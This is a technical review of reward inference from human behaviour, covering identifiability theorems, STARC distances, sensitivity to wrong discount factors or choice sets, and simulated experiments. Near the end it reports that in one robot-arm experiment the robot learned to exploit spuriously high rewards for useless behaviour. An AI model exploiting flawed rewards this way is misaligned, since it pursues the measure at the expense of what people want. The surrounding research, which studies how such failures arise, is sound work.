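Suppose a planning rule p turns the reward R into the observed policy π, so p(R) = π. Define a second rule q by q(R) = p(−R). Then q(−R) = p(R) = π. Under p the person pursues R with some human failings, while under q the person wants the opposite, −R, and systematically works against their own interests. The two accounts predict the same behaviour in every environment, so watching the person in new circumstances can't distinguish them, although it did help with the discount factor. A machine that maximised −R would get the lowest possible value of R.

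Preferring simpler accounts does not rule out the second account, which needs only two more minus signs. It also does not rule out a third, in which the person is perfectly rational and wants only to act exactly as they do. That account is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour. The true account cannot be much shorter, because it also has to imply the behaviour, and it will be longer if it includes details of the person's wants and failings that the behaviour does not reveal.

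In the example of two benefits, the person takes the early one seven times in ten. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the later benefit is worth 10.2. With β = −1, which describes someone who tends to take what they want less, the later benefit is worth 12.1, and the person would be better off waiting. Analysts assume that β is positive because they think people mostly choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and conclude that analysts need some, because these assumptions cannot be inferred from observation.

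### How far apart two rewards are

The remaining theorems describe how much the inferred reward changes when the assumed behavioural model is slightly wrong. We need a measure of distance between rewards to quantify this change.

Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two lists of rewards, misleads in both directions. Multiplying every reward by 100 moves the list a long way but changes no decision. Rewards of 0.01 for A and 0 for B lie very close to rewards of 0 for A and 0.01 for B, yet they rank A and B in opposite orders. The h terms of earlier sections cause trouble too, because they change the list without changing the ranking of policies. (Researchers call adding them potential shaping and usually write Φ for h.)

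Skalse and Abate therefore use a STARC metric, short for standardised reward comparison. For each reward R, they consider every reward that differs from it by shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its expected value. They take the member of this set with the smallest Euclidean length and divide it by that length, which gives the standardised reward s(R). (If the length is zero, s(R) is zero.) The distance is then

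d(R₁, R₂) = ½‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

It runs from 0, when the two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders.

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses among three options, and the choice has no later consequences. Shaping then adds the same constant to all three rewards, so the smallest version has a mean of zero. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0 and −1, and dividing by the length of this vector gives 0.71, 0 and −0.71. Rewards of 200, 100 and 0 give the same result, so their distance from the first list is zero. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are at distance 1. Swapping only the lower two rewards or only the upper two gives a distance of 0.5 in both cases, although swapping the upper two changes the person's favourite and swapping the lower two does not.

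Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning almost unrelated. By their formula, however, orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which in the three-option example is a correlation of 0.5, so the two rewards have a good deal in common. But a guarantee that allows an error of 0.5 is weak, because that is also the distance between any reward and complete indifference.

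The metric limits how much a machine can lose by following the wrong reward. Suppose it switches from one policy to another because R₂ ranks the new one at least as high. Measured by R₁, the loss is at most

U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × d(R₁, R₂)

where the constant U depends on the environment but not on the two rewards. A similar formula with a smaller constant gives a loss that some such switch will reach. Any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. EPIC, which was the most widely used measure when Skalse and Abate wrote, has neither, and it can place two rewards almost as far apart as possible even though they rank all policies identically.

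### When a better model guarantees a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures error in the inferred reward more simply, as the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred reward parameters θ̃ and the true ones θ*. It measures error in the behavioural model as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed policy from the person's real one.

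The first theorem by Hong and colleagues covers continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a person whose policy is as close as we like to the assumed one, for whom every recorded action is the most likely one, and whose true reward θ* is far from the inferred reward θ̃. To construct this person, they raise the probability density in a tiny interval around each recorded action, but only for someone whose true reward is θ*. The data stay the same, so the learner still infers θ̃. The construction works for any θ*, so they can choose one far from θ̃. They put the squared error above half of its largest possible value. If θ̃ lies in the middle of a one-dimensional range, the error can reach only a quarter of that maximum, but it still does not shrink as the model improves.

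In their illustration, a person picks numbers between 0 and 1. The person likes low numbers but overrates a tiny region around 1 by a factor of a billion. The dataset contains a single choice, the number 1, so the learner wrongly concludes that the person likes high numbers. If the region has a nominal width of 10⁻¹², the divergence between the two policies is only about 0.006. However, the person picks a number in that region only about once in 3,400 choices, so the misleading dataset would hardly ever occur. The number 1 is the most likely choice only in the sense that its probability density is highest.

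The second theorem averages over datasets, which makes such accidents unimportant. It has two conditions. Exactly one θ must fit best, and the policies must be strongly log-concave, which means that the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where the average on the right is over the states the person visits, and the divergence compares the two policies at the true reward.

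With unlimited data the proof is short. The learner picks θ̃ to maximise the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's choices. Because of the curvature, moving from θ̃ to θ* lowers this average by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². No model can give the choices a higher average log-probability than the person's real policy does, and the assumed model at θ* falls short of that maximum by exactly the divergence. So (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is at most the divergence. This argument needs the curvature condition only for the assumed model, which an analyst can check. (Hong and colleagues' longer proof averages one term over the choices the person would make at θ̃, although the data come from θ*. The short argument avoids that step.)

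The theorem's limit can be close to the actual error or far above it. Suppose the person in the two-benefit example has a discount factor of 0.9 and values the later benefit at 10.17, but the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.89. The analyst infers a value of 10.28, a squared error of 0.013. If the analyst knows that the value lies between 10 and 10.5, the theorem limits the squared error to 0.014. If the analyst instead assumes a discount factor of 0.5 and allows values from 10 to 20, the squared error is 66 and the theorem's limit is about 1,050, even though no squared error in that range can exceed 100. The limit is this loose when the model predicts a nearly certain choice, because the log-probability is then almost a straight line, which makes c very small and 2/c very large.

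An analyst cannot compute the right-hand side from data because it requires the true reward. The analyst who assumes 0.5 reproduces the observed 70% exactly, so the divergence is zero at the inferred reward, but it is 0.87 at the true reward.

Log-concavity can also fail. It requires that once an action becomes less likely as a parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again as the parameter keeps rising. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

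To apply the theorem to short-sightedness, they limit the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. If the person's factor is γ* and the analyst assumes γ̃, the average divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (maximum reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

With four actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, this limit is 0.08/0.003, or about 27. A divergence of 27 would mean that the assumed model typically makes the person's choices hundreds of billions of times less likely than they really are. Even with c = 1, the limit on the squared error would be 53. The formula proves that the divergence goes to zero as the two discount factors approach each other, but it is far too loose to give a useful guarantee when they differ by 0.01. The companion formula for false beliefs about how actions lead to new states has the same weakness, because it divides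 by (1 − γ)². Reward errors in the experiments, which the next section covers, stayed well below such limits.

### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every reward the person might have. Let f be the assumed behavioural model and g the real one. They call f ε-robust to g if R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂). A learner that assumes f but sees behaviour produced by g will then always infer a reward within ε of the true one. The definition also requires that any two rewards that produce the same behaviour under f lie within ε of each other, that f can produce every policy g can, and that f and g differ.

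For the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, Skalse and Abate show that an error satisfies this definition exactly when the person always behaves as the assumed model would under some reward no more than ε from the person's own. Their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shows that for ε = 0.05, the part of the reward that remains after removing shaping can change by about 10% of its length.

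Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if the rationality parameter β is wrong but the Boltzmann model is otherwise correct, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly, because the error only rescales the rewards. The result requires the same β for all the choices in the data.

The ranking stays the same even in the two-benefit example, where today's benefit is fixed at 10 and the rewards cannot simply scale up. Waiting has a discounted value of 9.2 if β is 1 and 5.8 if β is 0.2, both less than the 10 from taking today's benefit. The best choice would differ between the two values of β only in a different environment, where both benefits are available today.

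An analyst who needs only the best policy can tolerate a much less accurate model of behaviour. According to the 2023 paper, the Boltzmann model identifies the right optimal policies whenever the best actions are the most common and no action has probability zero, whatever the exact shape of the noise. People who follow the maximum-entropy model do not always choose the best action most often. In the first section's example of three equally good routes, they choose the shared road twice as often as the separate route. If the separate route were better by 0.3, they would still take the shared road 60% of the time, and an analyst using plain Boltzmann choice would wrongly infer that the shared road leads to the best route.

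Optimal choice is the least robust of the three assumptions. Many rewards have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently, so once ε is small enough, the assumption is not robust to any error, except in a trivial case with one state and two actions.

#### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous behavioural model is robust to every small change in the policy, for any ε below 1. Suppose someone chooses A over B 50.1% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 0.004 in A's favour. If a slight habit of picking the first option accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that, the person actually prefers B by the same amount. The habit barely changes the behaviour, but it reverses the ranking, so the STARC distance is 1. The person hardly cares which option they get, so a machine that chose the wrong one would do little harm. The STARC distance doesn't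 reflect this because STARC rescales all rewards to the same length.

We can exclude such cases by setting a minimum length for the part of the reward list that remains after removing shaping. A minimum for the whole list is not enough, because a large shaping term can make the list long without affecting behaviour. We also need a maximum length for the remaining part. Someone who gets 100 from A, 50 from B and 0 from C will choose A practically every time, and so will someone who gets 100 from A, 0 from B and 50 from C, but these rewards are 0.5 apart. With both limits in place, a sufficiently small change in a Boltzmann policy can cause only a small STARC error. This is because the rewards that remain after removing shaping form a closed and bounded set, and each produces a different policy, so nearby policies must come from nearby rewards.

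### Why a tiny error in the discount factor can matter

The result for the discount factor is more worrying. Suppose a standard model assumes a discount factor γ₁, but the person uses a different one, γ₂. In any environment where actions affect what happens next, the model is not ε-robust to that person for any ε below 0.5, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are.

To see why, take any reward that fits the behaviour under γ₁ and add γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step. Suppose the person passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Under γ₁, the step into s₁ adds γ₁Φ(s₁), and the step out of it subtracts Φ(s₁), discounted once, so the two cancel. The same happens at every later state. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, which is the same for every policy, so behaviour does not change. If we judge the same reward with γ₂, the step into s₁ still adds γ₁Φ(s₁), but the step out now subtracts γ₂Φ(s₁). The total change in the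 return is

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂)[Φ(s₁) + γ₂Φ(s₂) + γ₂²Φ(s₃) + …]

The sum in brackets depends on which states the person visits, so it can change the ranking of policies. Φ can be arbitrarily large even when γ₁ − γ₂ is tiny.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a person who can go straight to a destination or stop at one place on the way. Suppose the direct trip has a reward of 1 and the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.94. Shaping the first reward in the table with Φ = 100 at the stop and zero elsewhere gives the second reward.

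| | Reward on the way to the stop | Reward after the stop | Value of detour at γ = 0.94 | Value of detour at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.90 |
| Second reward | 94 | −98 | 1.88 | 0.90 |

At 0.94 both rewards make the detour worth 1.88, so they predict the same behaviour and the data cannot distinguish them. At 0.95 the detour is still better under the first reward, but the direct trip is better under the second.

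The general proof uses a reward made up only of shaping, together with its negative. Both produce the same behaviour under the discount factor that defines the shaping, but when judged with any other factor, they rank policies in opposite orders and are a distance of 1 apart. Whatever reward the learner returns must therefore be at least 0.5 from one of them. Changing the factor used for judging does not help, because the person's factor and the assumed factor differ, and the judging factor can match at most one of them.

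An error in the transition dynamics, the rules for how actions lead to new states, has the same effect. Suppose an action leads to X with probability 0.90 and otherwise to Y. Adding 0.1x to the reward for reaching X and subtracting 0.9x from the reward for reaching Y leaves the expected reward unchanged. If the probability is really 0.91, these adjustments change the expected reward by 0.01x, and x can be as large as we like. Skalse and Abate also give an example on a slippery grid, where a move to the right ends directly right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for directly right and 2 for each diagonal. On a grid that is not slippery, the first reward encourages moves to the right and the second penalises them.

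The discounting theorem does not apply where actions have no effect on later states, which is how analysts usually model comparisons between single responses from a language model. The theorem becomes relevant once the reward covers a conversation or a task with several steps.

### Limits on the reward

In the table, the second reward fits only if the person gains 94 by reaching the stop and then loses 98. If the analyst knows that every reward is between −10 and 10, Φ at the stop can be at most 10.6. Moving from 0.94 to 0.95 then lowers the value of the detour by at most 0.11 relative to the first reward, far too little to cancel the detour's advantage of 0.9.

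More generally, suppose Φ always lies between −B and B. The discounted sum in brackets is then at most B/(1 − γ₂) in size, so shaping can change the difference in value between two policies that start in the same state by at most

2B|γ₁ − γ₂| / (1 − γ₂)

With γ₁ = 0.94, γ₂ = 0.95 and B = 1, this is 0.4. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of policies can range from 0 to 20, so shaping can reverse the ranking of two policies only if their values are fairly close. Limiting the rewards themselves gives less protection when the process never ends. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, Φ can still be as large as 2/(1 − 0.94), or about 33, and the formula gives a change of up to 13, about a third of the range of values.

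An analyst can also restrict the form of the reward. If the person cares about only one transition, such as reaching a particular goal, a wrong discount factor no longer prevents the analyst from finding the optimal policy, according to the 2023 paper. The discount factor does not affect which policy is best when there is only one reward to pursue. Setting the reward of one action to zero in every state, as in the bus garage, rules out shaping. An error of 0.01 in the discount factor then changes the estimated running cost by only 0.008.

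Any such restriction must hold for the person being modelled, and the restriction in the bus garage example would fail if worn engines had a lower trade-in value. Letting the replacement reward vary freely brings the shaping problem back. The problem also remains if rewards can depend only on the state and the action, not the next state. This requirement stops the analyst from moving reward between next states directly, but shaping can still use the average of Φ over those states.

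Skalse and Abate also point out that for every true reward, however ordinary, another reward fits equally well but leads to very different behaviour under a new discount factor. The learner must be unable to return that other reward, so it is not enough to assume that the person's true reward is reasonable. An analyst who is unsure of a restriction can still get a probabilistic guarantee. The error is at most ε with at least 95% probability if a set of rewards contains the true one with 95% probability, the model is ε-robust within that set, and the learner always returns a reward from the set when one fits.

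### Why the two sets of theorems disagree

Both sets of theorems can be right because they answer different questions.

| | Hong and colleagues' second theorem | Skalse and Abate's discounting theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between rewards | Squared difference in parameters | STARC |
| Rewards allowed | Exactly one fits best | Any reward function |
| What the guarantee covers | The person's actual reward, averaged over datasets | Every reward the person might have |
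| Effect of a small error in γ | Small, but the limit may be very loose | Distance of at least 0.5 in the worst case |

The assumption about which rewards are possible matters most for the discount factor. Hong and colleagues treat ambiguity about the reward as a separate problem and assume it away, while Skalse and Abate's proof relies entirely on it. In the bus garage example, an analyst who sets the replacement reward to zero removes this ambiguity, so small errors have small effects, as in Hong and colleagues' result. If the analyst lets every reward vary, the ambiguity remains and Skalse and Abate's result applies. An analyst who reports that a reward is insensitive to the discount factor should therefore also say what ruled out reward shaping.

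The two distances also protect against different failures. Parameters of 0.01 and −0.01 have a squared distance of only 0.0004, but they can rank every policy in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues chose not to measure how well a machine performs with the inferred reward, because in some environments a tiny difference between rewards causes a large loss. The STARC distance limits this loss, but only for the dynamics and discount factor used to compute the distance. Skalse and Abate show that if either the dynamics or the discount factor changes, even a correct Boltzmann model cannot guarantee good behaviour unless the analyst restricts the rewards.

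### People who do not discount exponentially

All these results assume that each extra step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, where a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends part of the theory to this kind of discounting.

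Their example is a gym membership. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home. With k = 1, a person who has not yet bought the membership values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so buying looks worthwhile. Once they have bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and they would rather go home. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home and never buys it. Under exponential discounting, all three would behave identically.

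Skalse and Abate give each type a Boltzmann version and show that the reward is still ambiguous even if the analyst knows the discount function exactly. In nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, each reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the observed person but a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless the two kinds of discounting give the same weight to the next step. A person with k = 1 gives the next step a weight of 0.5, so a machine that learned from them and then planned on their behalf with a discount factor of 0.95 could choose badly, even though the analyst had modelled the person correctly.

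They leave the case of an analyst who assumes the wrong discount function to later work, but the gym example illustrates what can happen. Suppose the analyst watches the naive person and assumes exponential discounting with optimal choice. No discount factor makes it worth paying for a membership and then going straight home. If going home has a reward of zero, the analyst must conclude that buying the membership has a reward of at least zero, when its true reward is −1. A machine that acted on this estimate would treat buying a membership that the person will never use as harmless.

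## Experiments that plant a known bias and measure the reward error

In the gym example we chose the person's rewards ourselves, so we could see where the analyst's estimate went wrong. Researchers make the same comparison in simulation. They fix a true reward, simulate a person who pursues it with a chosen bias, infer a reward from the behaviour under a standard model, and compare the two rewards. With the two benefits, we could set the later one's value at 18.3 and simulate a person with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, who takes the early benefit 70% of the time. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer a value of 10.2 for the later benefit, which is 8.1 too low.

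An experiment like this measures the error that one bias causes in one environment. It cannot show which biases real people have, or how strong they are. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains that it used simulated people because experimenters can't assign a bias to a real person and don't know a real person's true reward. Asking people what they want would not establish their true reward, because experimenters would need assumptions about bias to interpret the answers and could not tell from the data whether those assumptions were wrong.

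### How the error grows with the bias

Hong and colleagues, whose second theorem limits the reward error by the divergence between the assumed and real policies, also measured how the two are related in practice. They built three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares, in which a simulated person tries to reach a goal with a reward of 3 while avoiding lava, or settles for a waypoint with a reward of 1. Each move has a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. One kind of person has a discount factor below the correct 0.98 and stops too readily at the nearer waypoint. Another underestimates the chance of a stray move and heads past the lava to the goal. The analyst assumes a noisily optimal person with neither bias and infers only the goal's reward, from 64 possible values between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues calculated exactly how often each person would visit each square, so the results contain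 no sampling error.

For both biases, the reward error grew less than proportionally with the policy divergence, without sudden jumps. In one gridworld, the false belief about stray moves distorted the reward much faster than in the others, but it also changed the person's behaviour faster. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

The design partly explains this pattern. The true value is 3 and the estimate has to lie between 1 and 4, so the error cannot exceed 2 and the curve has to flatten eventually. A curve that flattens is steepest at the start, so the first small departures from the model add the most error per unit of divergence.

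The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game where a pilot steers a falling craft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was again one number, the pad's horizontal position. Hong and colleagues simulated pilots with false beliefs about how strongly the engines push the craft sideways, and pilots whose training had stopped early.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers pooled the games, trained a neural network to imitate them, and treated the network as the true "human" policy, rather than inferring a reward from the games directly. For the analyst's model, they used a mixture that followed this policy with probability α and a near-optimal pilot otherwise. As α rose, both the policy divergence and the reward error fell.

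This is weaker evidence about people than it first appears. The network averages over ten pilots who may have made different mistakes. At α = 1 the analyst's model is identical to the policy that generated the data, so the error had to be small there, and only its steady fall before that point is informative. In practice, researchers cannot improve a behavioural model by mixing in part of the true policy, and a new model may fix one error while adding another. The experiment also avoids the problem of the unknown reward, because the game tells players where to land.

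The half-trained pilots in these simulations did not improve while they were being observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who do. Suppose we know only that the person's average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. Such a person ends up taking the best action almost every time, whether it is slightly better than the alternatives or far better. An analyst can therefore learn which action is best, but no method can guarantee to recover how much better it is. If the person instead settles into Boltzmann choice with a known β, the analyst can recover these differences from the long-run frequencies of the actions. The Lunar Lander experiment could not have shown this problem, because the position of the pad determines which actions are best.

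### Biases that reveal more than perfect choice

Chan and colleagues instead asked how much an analyst could learn from a biased person if the analyst knew the bias exactly. They created eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part of the equation that defines the value of a state. For example, replacing the maximum over actions with a noisy average gives Boltzmann choice, and distorting the transition probabilities gives optimism or an illusion of control. They simulated each kind at several strengths in 20 small random environments.

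With 30 recorded steps, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had some strength at which the analyst learned more than from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses. This compares the best setting for each kind, and extreme settings often made inference worse. The result has a general explanation. Suppose A is better than B by either 0.5 or 1. A rational person always picks A, so their choices can't distinguish the two cases. With β = 1, a Boltzmann person picks A 62% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

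Short-sightedness can similarly help an analyst infer rewards. In one of their gridworlds, a large reward of 4 lies beyond a hole in the ice, and a closer square is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person takes the long way round the hole in both cases. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the closer square if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0. An analyst who knows that the person plans five steps ahead can tell from the route what the closer square is worth.

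The same habit misleads an analyst who assumes Boltzmann choice. When the person heads for the closer reward, the analyst concludes that it is worth nearly as much as the distant one. But a person who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the distant reward, so the choice gives no information about that reward's value.

Chan and colleagues again found a benefit from a known bias in a simulated motorway merge, with four equally likely rewards that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. They measured inference by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true reward. Ignoring the data would give a log loss of log 4, or 1.386. The last two columns of the table come from a second method, which returns one best-fitting reward. They show how similar this reward is to the true one (1 is a perfect match in direction) and the return from acting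 on it, as a share of the best possible return.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity to true reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 | 93.9% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 | 98.1% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 | 85.6% |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so the analyst learned almost nothing about that reward. Drivers with shorter horizons left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The table also shows that an inaccurate inferred reward can still lead to good performance. The reward inferred from the seven-step driver matched the true one poorly, but acting on it earned 85.6% of the possible return, because there were few situations in this task where a wrong reward could lower the return.

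When Chan and colleagues gave the analyst a Boltzmann model with β = 10 in place of the correct one, inference worsened by much more than it varied between one correctly modelled bias and another. The analyst could even do worse than by ignoring the data. This can happen because the log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. An analyst who wrongly reduces the probability of the true reward to 1% has a loss of 4.6. Hong and colleagues measured how far a single estimate was from the truth, which does not penalise misplaced confidence.

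Approximate knowledge of the bias helped a good deal. In many cases, an analyst who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice. So did an analyst who modelled a short planning horizon as a low discount factor, or the reverse.

A wrong value of β can also damage the inferred reward, according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022), which combines simulations with a user study. The inferred rewards were much worse when the model overestimated people's rationality. Fitting β to human data for each type of feedback improved them, even when people also had systematic biases. A wrong β merely rescales the reward when one β applies to all the data and the rescaled reward stays within the limits the analyst has set. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the second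 condition explicitly. The first may fail because people may be more careful when they compare two options than when they give a demonstration.

### Options the person never considered

The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over all available actions, so the analyst also has to assume which actions were available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping keeps them from noticing the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper likes bright wrapping and high prices.

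They tested such errors in four 20-by-20 gridworlds, where a robot learns from one demonstration how much a person dislikes lava and long journeys. The simulated person picks the best route from one set, but the robot assumes the person chose from a different set. Regret is how much less true return the robot earns than one given the right set. For scale, reaching the goal is worth 2.

| Routes the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best route? | Mean regret |
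|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the wrong set usually did not change what the robot did. The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would pick the same route from either set, swapping the sets turns a loss into an equal gain. When both orders are equally likely, the average regret is therefore exactly zero. But real people's blind spots are not drawn from a symmetric distribution, so this result gives little reassurance about any particular blind spot.

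The largest regret in the last row was 24.7, more than twelve times the value of reaching the goal. Freedman and colleagues attribute the worst cases to the robot inferring the reverse of what the person wants. For example, a person who can choose only between two bad routes might pick the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's assumed set leaves out the other bad route and includes several shorter and safer ones, the person seems to have picked the longest route with the most lava, and the robot infers that the person likes long routes and lava. With 24 trials per row and such extreme values, the mean of 2.059 has a standard error of about 1.3. The trials show that very large regrets occasionally occur, but they give only a rough estimate of the average. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options when in doubt, since this makes the person's choice less likely to look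 like the worst one available.

In another trial, with a more realistic blind spot, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an ending to a human. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected that route, and the regret was 0.666.

More recent work models this kind of blind spot as limited attention. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 journeys by a driver who tends to ignore ice on the road. They gave standard IRL the true rewards for reaching the destination and hitting obstacles, and let it fit β, a rate of random actions, a discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice. The best-fitting model still drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes never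 arrived. The original driver crossed two patches of ice between traffic cones about equally often, whereas the fitted model crossed the first and mostly avoided the second.

A wrong behavioural model sometimes produces a poor fit, which warns the analyst. Whether it does depends on how freely the reward can vary. Banerjee and colleagues allowed only simple bonuses for ice, and a reward that could differ for every action at every location might have hidden the problem. They also chose this scenario to show that the failure can occur, so it is weak evidence of how often it does.

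They could also recover the driver's attentional habits, from 1,000 simulated drivers in small gridworlds and 215 in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. In the gridworlds, habits with minor consequences were easier to detect. A driver inclined to overlook parked cars will usually notice them anyway, because the penalty for hitting one is so large, so the inclination barely affects their behaviour. All of these estimates treated the true reward as known.

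### Learning the bias from data

Because assuming the wrong bias can cause large errors in the learned reward, an analyst might prefer to learn the bias too. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to do this, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for the minimal extra assumptions needed. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also needed either some tasks with a known true reward or the assumption that the person is close to optimal.

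The experiments simulated twelve kinds of people in 14-by-14 gridworlds. Six were either optimal or biased, for example short-sighted or overconfident, and the other six were noisy versions of these. A neural network learned to imitate the person's planning, and the analyst then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour. When known rewards were available, the network trained on 7,000 tasks that had them, which left 1,000 tasks with rewards to infer. The table gives the return from acting on the inferred reward, as a share of the maximum, and the share of actions the model predicted correctly after the walls had moved.

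| Behavioural model | Return, average of all twelve | Return, optimal person | Actions predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned, no starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
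| Exact near-optimal planner | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But for an optimal person, replacing the exact planner with a network lowered the score by about 11 percentage points, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning. In their appendix, the exact planner scored between 87.5% and 98.9% for the five noiseless biased people, even though it assumed the wrong kind of planning, but only 8.7% for a Boltzmann person. In these gridworlds, ignoring noise lowered the score far more than ignoring short-sightedness.

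The last column is a striking example of why predictive accuracy is a poor test of a reward. The model that predicted an optimal person's actions best had learned a nearly worthless reward, and the model that predicted them worst had learned the best one. (Several actions are often equally good in these gridworlds, which lowers the accuracy of every model.)

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the performance loss from learning. It trained a network on many tasks with known rewards to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a model of planning. On the gridworld benchmark of Shah and colleagues, this method came close to the maximum return for every kind of simulated person.

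They also tested it with richer rewards, in simulated robot-arm tasks. The harder task was to pick up and place an object, with a reward that included guidance for grasping and a large bonus for success. The simulated demonstrator only reached towards the target and never picked anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrator, including an IRL method, made no progress.

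Consistent errors did less harm than random ones. The network performed well when the demonstrator always reached for the wrong place, as long as the right place could be inferred from the wrong one. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that a known bias can preserve or even add information about the reward.

The method needs a lot of data. For demonstrators who circled around a wrong position, the pick-and-place result was 78% with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states per task, but 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states. Where the labelled states left gaps, the network sometimes assigned high rewards to useless behaviour, and the robot learned to exploit those rewards.

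A harder obstacle is that the method works only if people behave in training as they will in use. An experimenter can know people's rewards by assigning them a task, as in Lunar Lander. But people may be more careful, or careless in different ways, when they pursue their own goals, which are the ones a reward model is meant to learn.

### Gradual growth and the worst case

The newer experiments do not show whether reward error grows gradually in richer environments. Schwarzer and colleagues used more complex rewards, but their method has no fixed behavioural model whose error they could increase step by step. Banerjee and colleagues examined errors in predicted behaviour and held the main rewards at their true values. Both studies used only simulated people. The evidence for gradual growth still comes mainly from Hong and colleagues' experiments in small gridworlds and Lunar Lander, each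 of which had one unknown number.

Skalse and Abate's worst-case theorem about tiny errors in the discount factor relies on rewards that can absorb shaping terms. These experiments exclude such rewards because they estimate only a single number, the value of a goal. They therefore don't test the theorem, and a smooth curve in them doesn't show that a neural network with millions of free parameters would behave as well.

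Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, come closer to such a test. They simulated people who share one reward but have different discount factors, and let the reward of every state vary. In their simplest environment, with two people, they tried many pairs of discount factors and for each pair found a reward that reproduced both people's behaviour exactly. About 40% of these rewards transferred badly to new tasks, with an error above 0.5 on their measure. An analyst who had picked the wrong pair could not have discovered the mistake from the fit.

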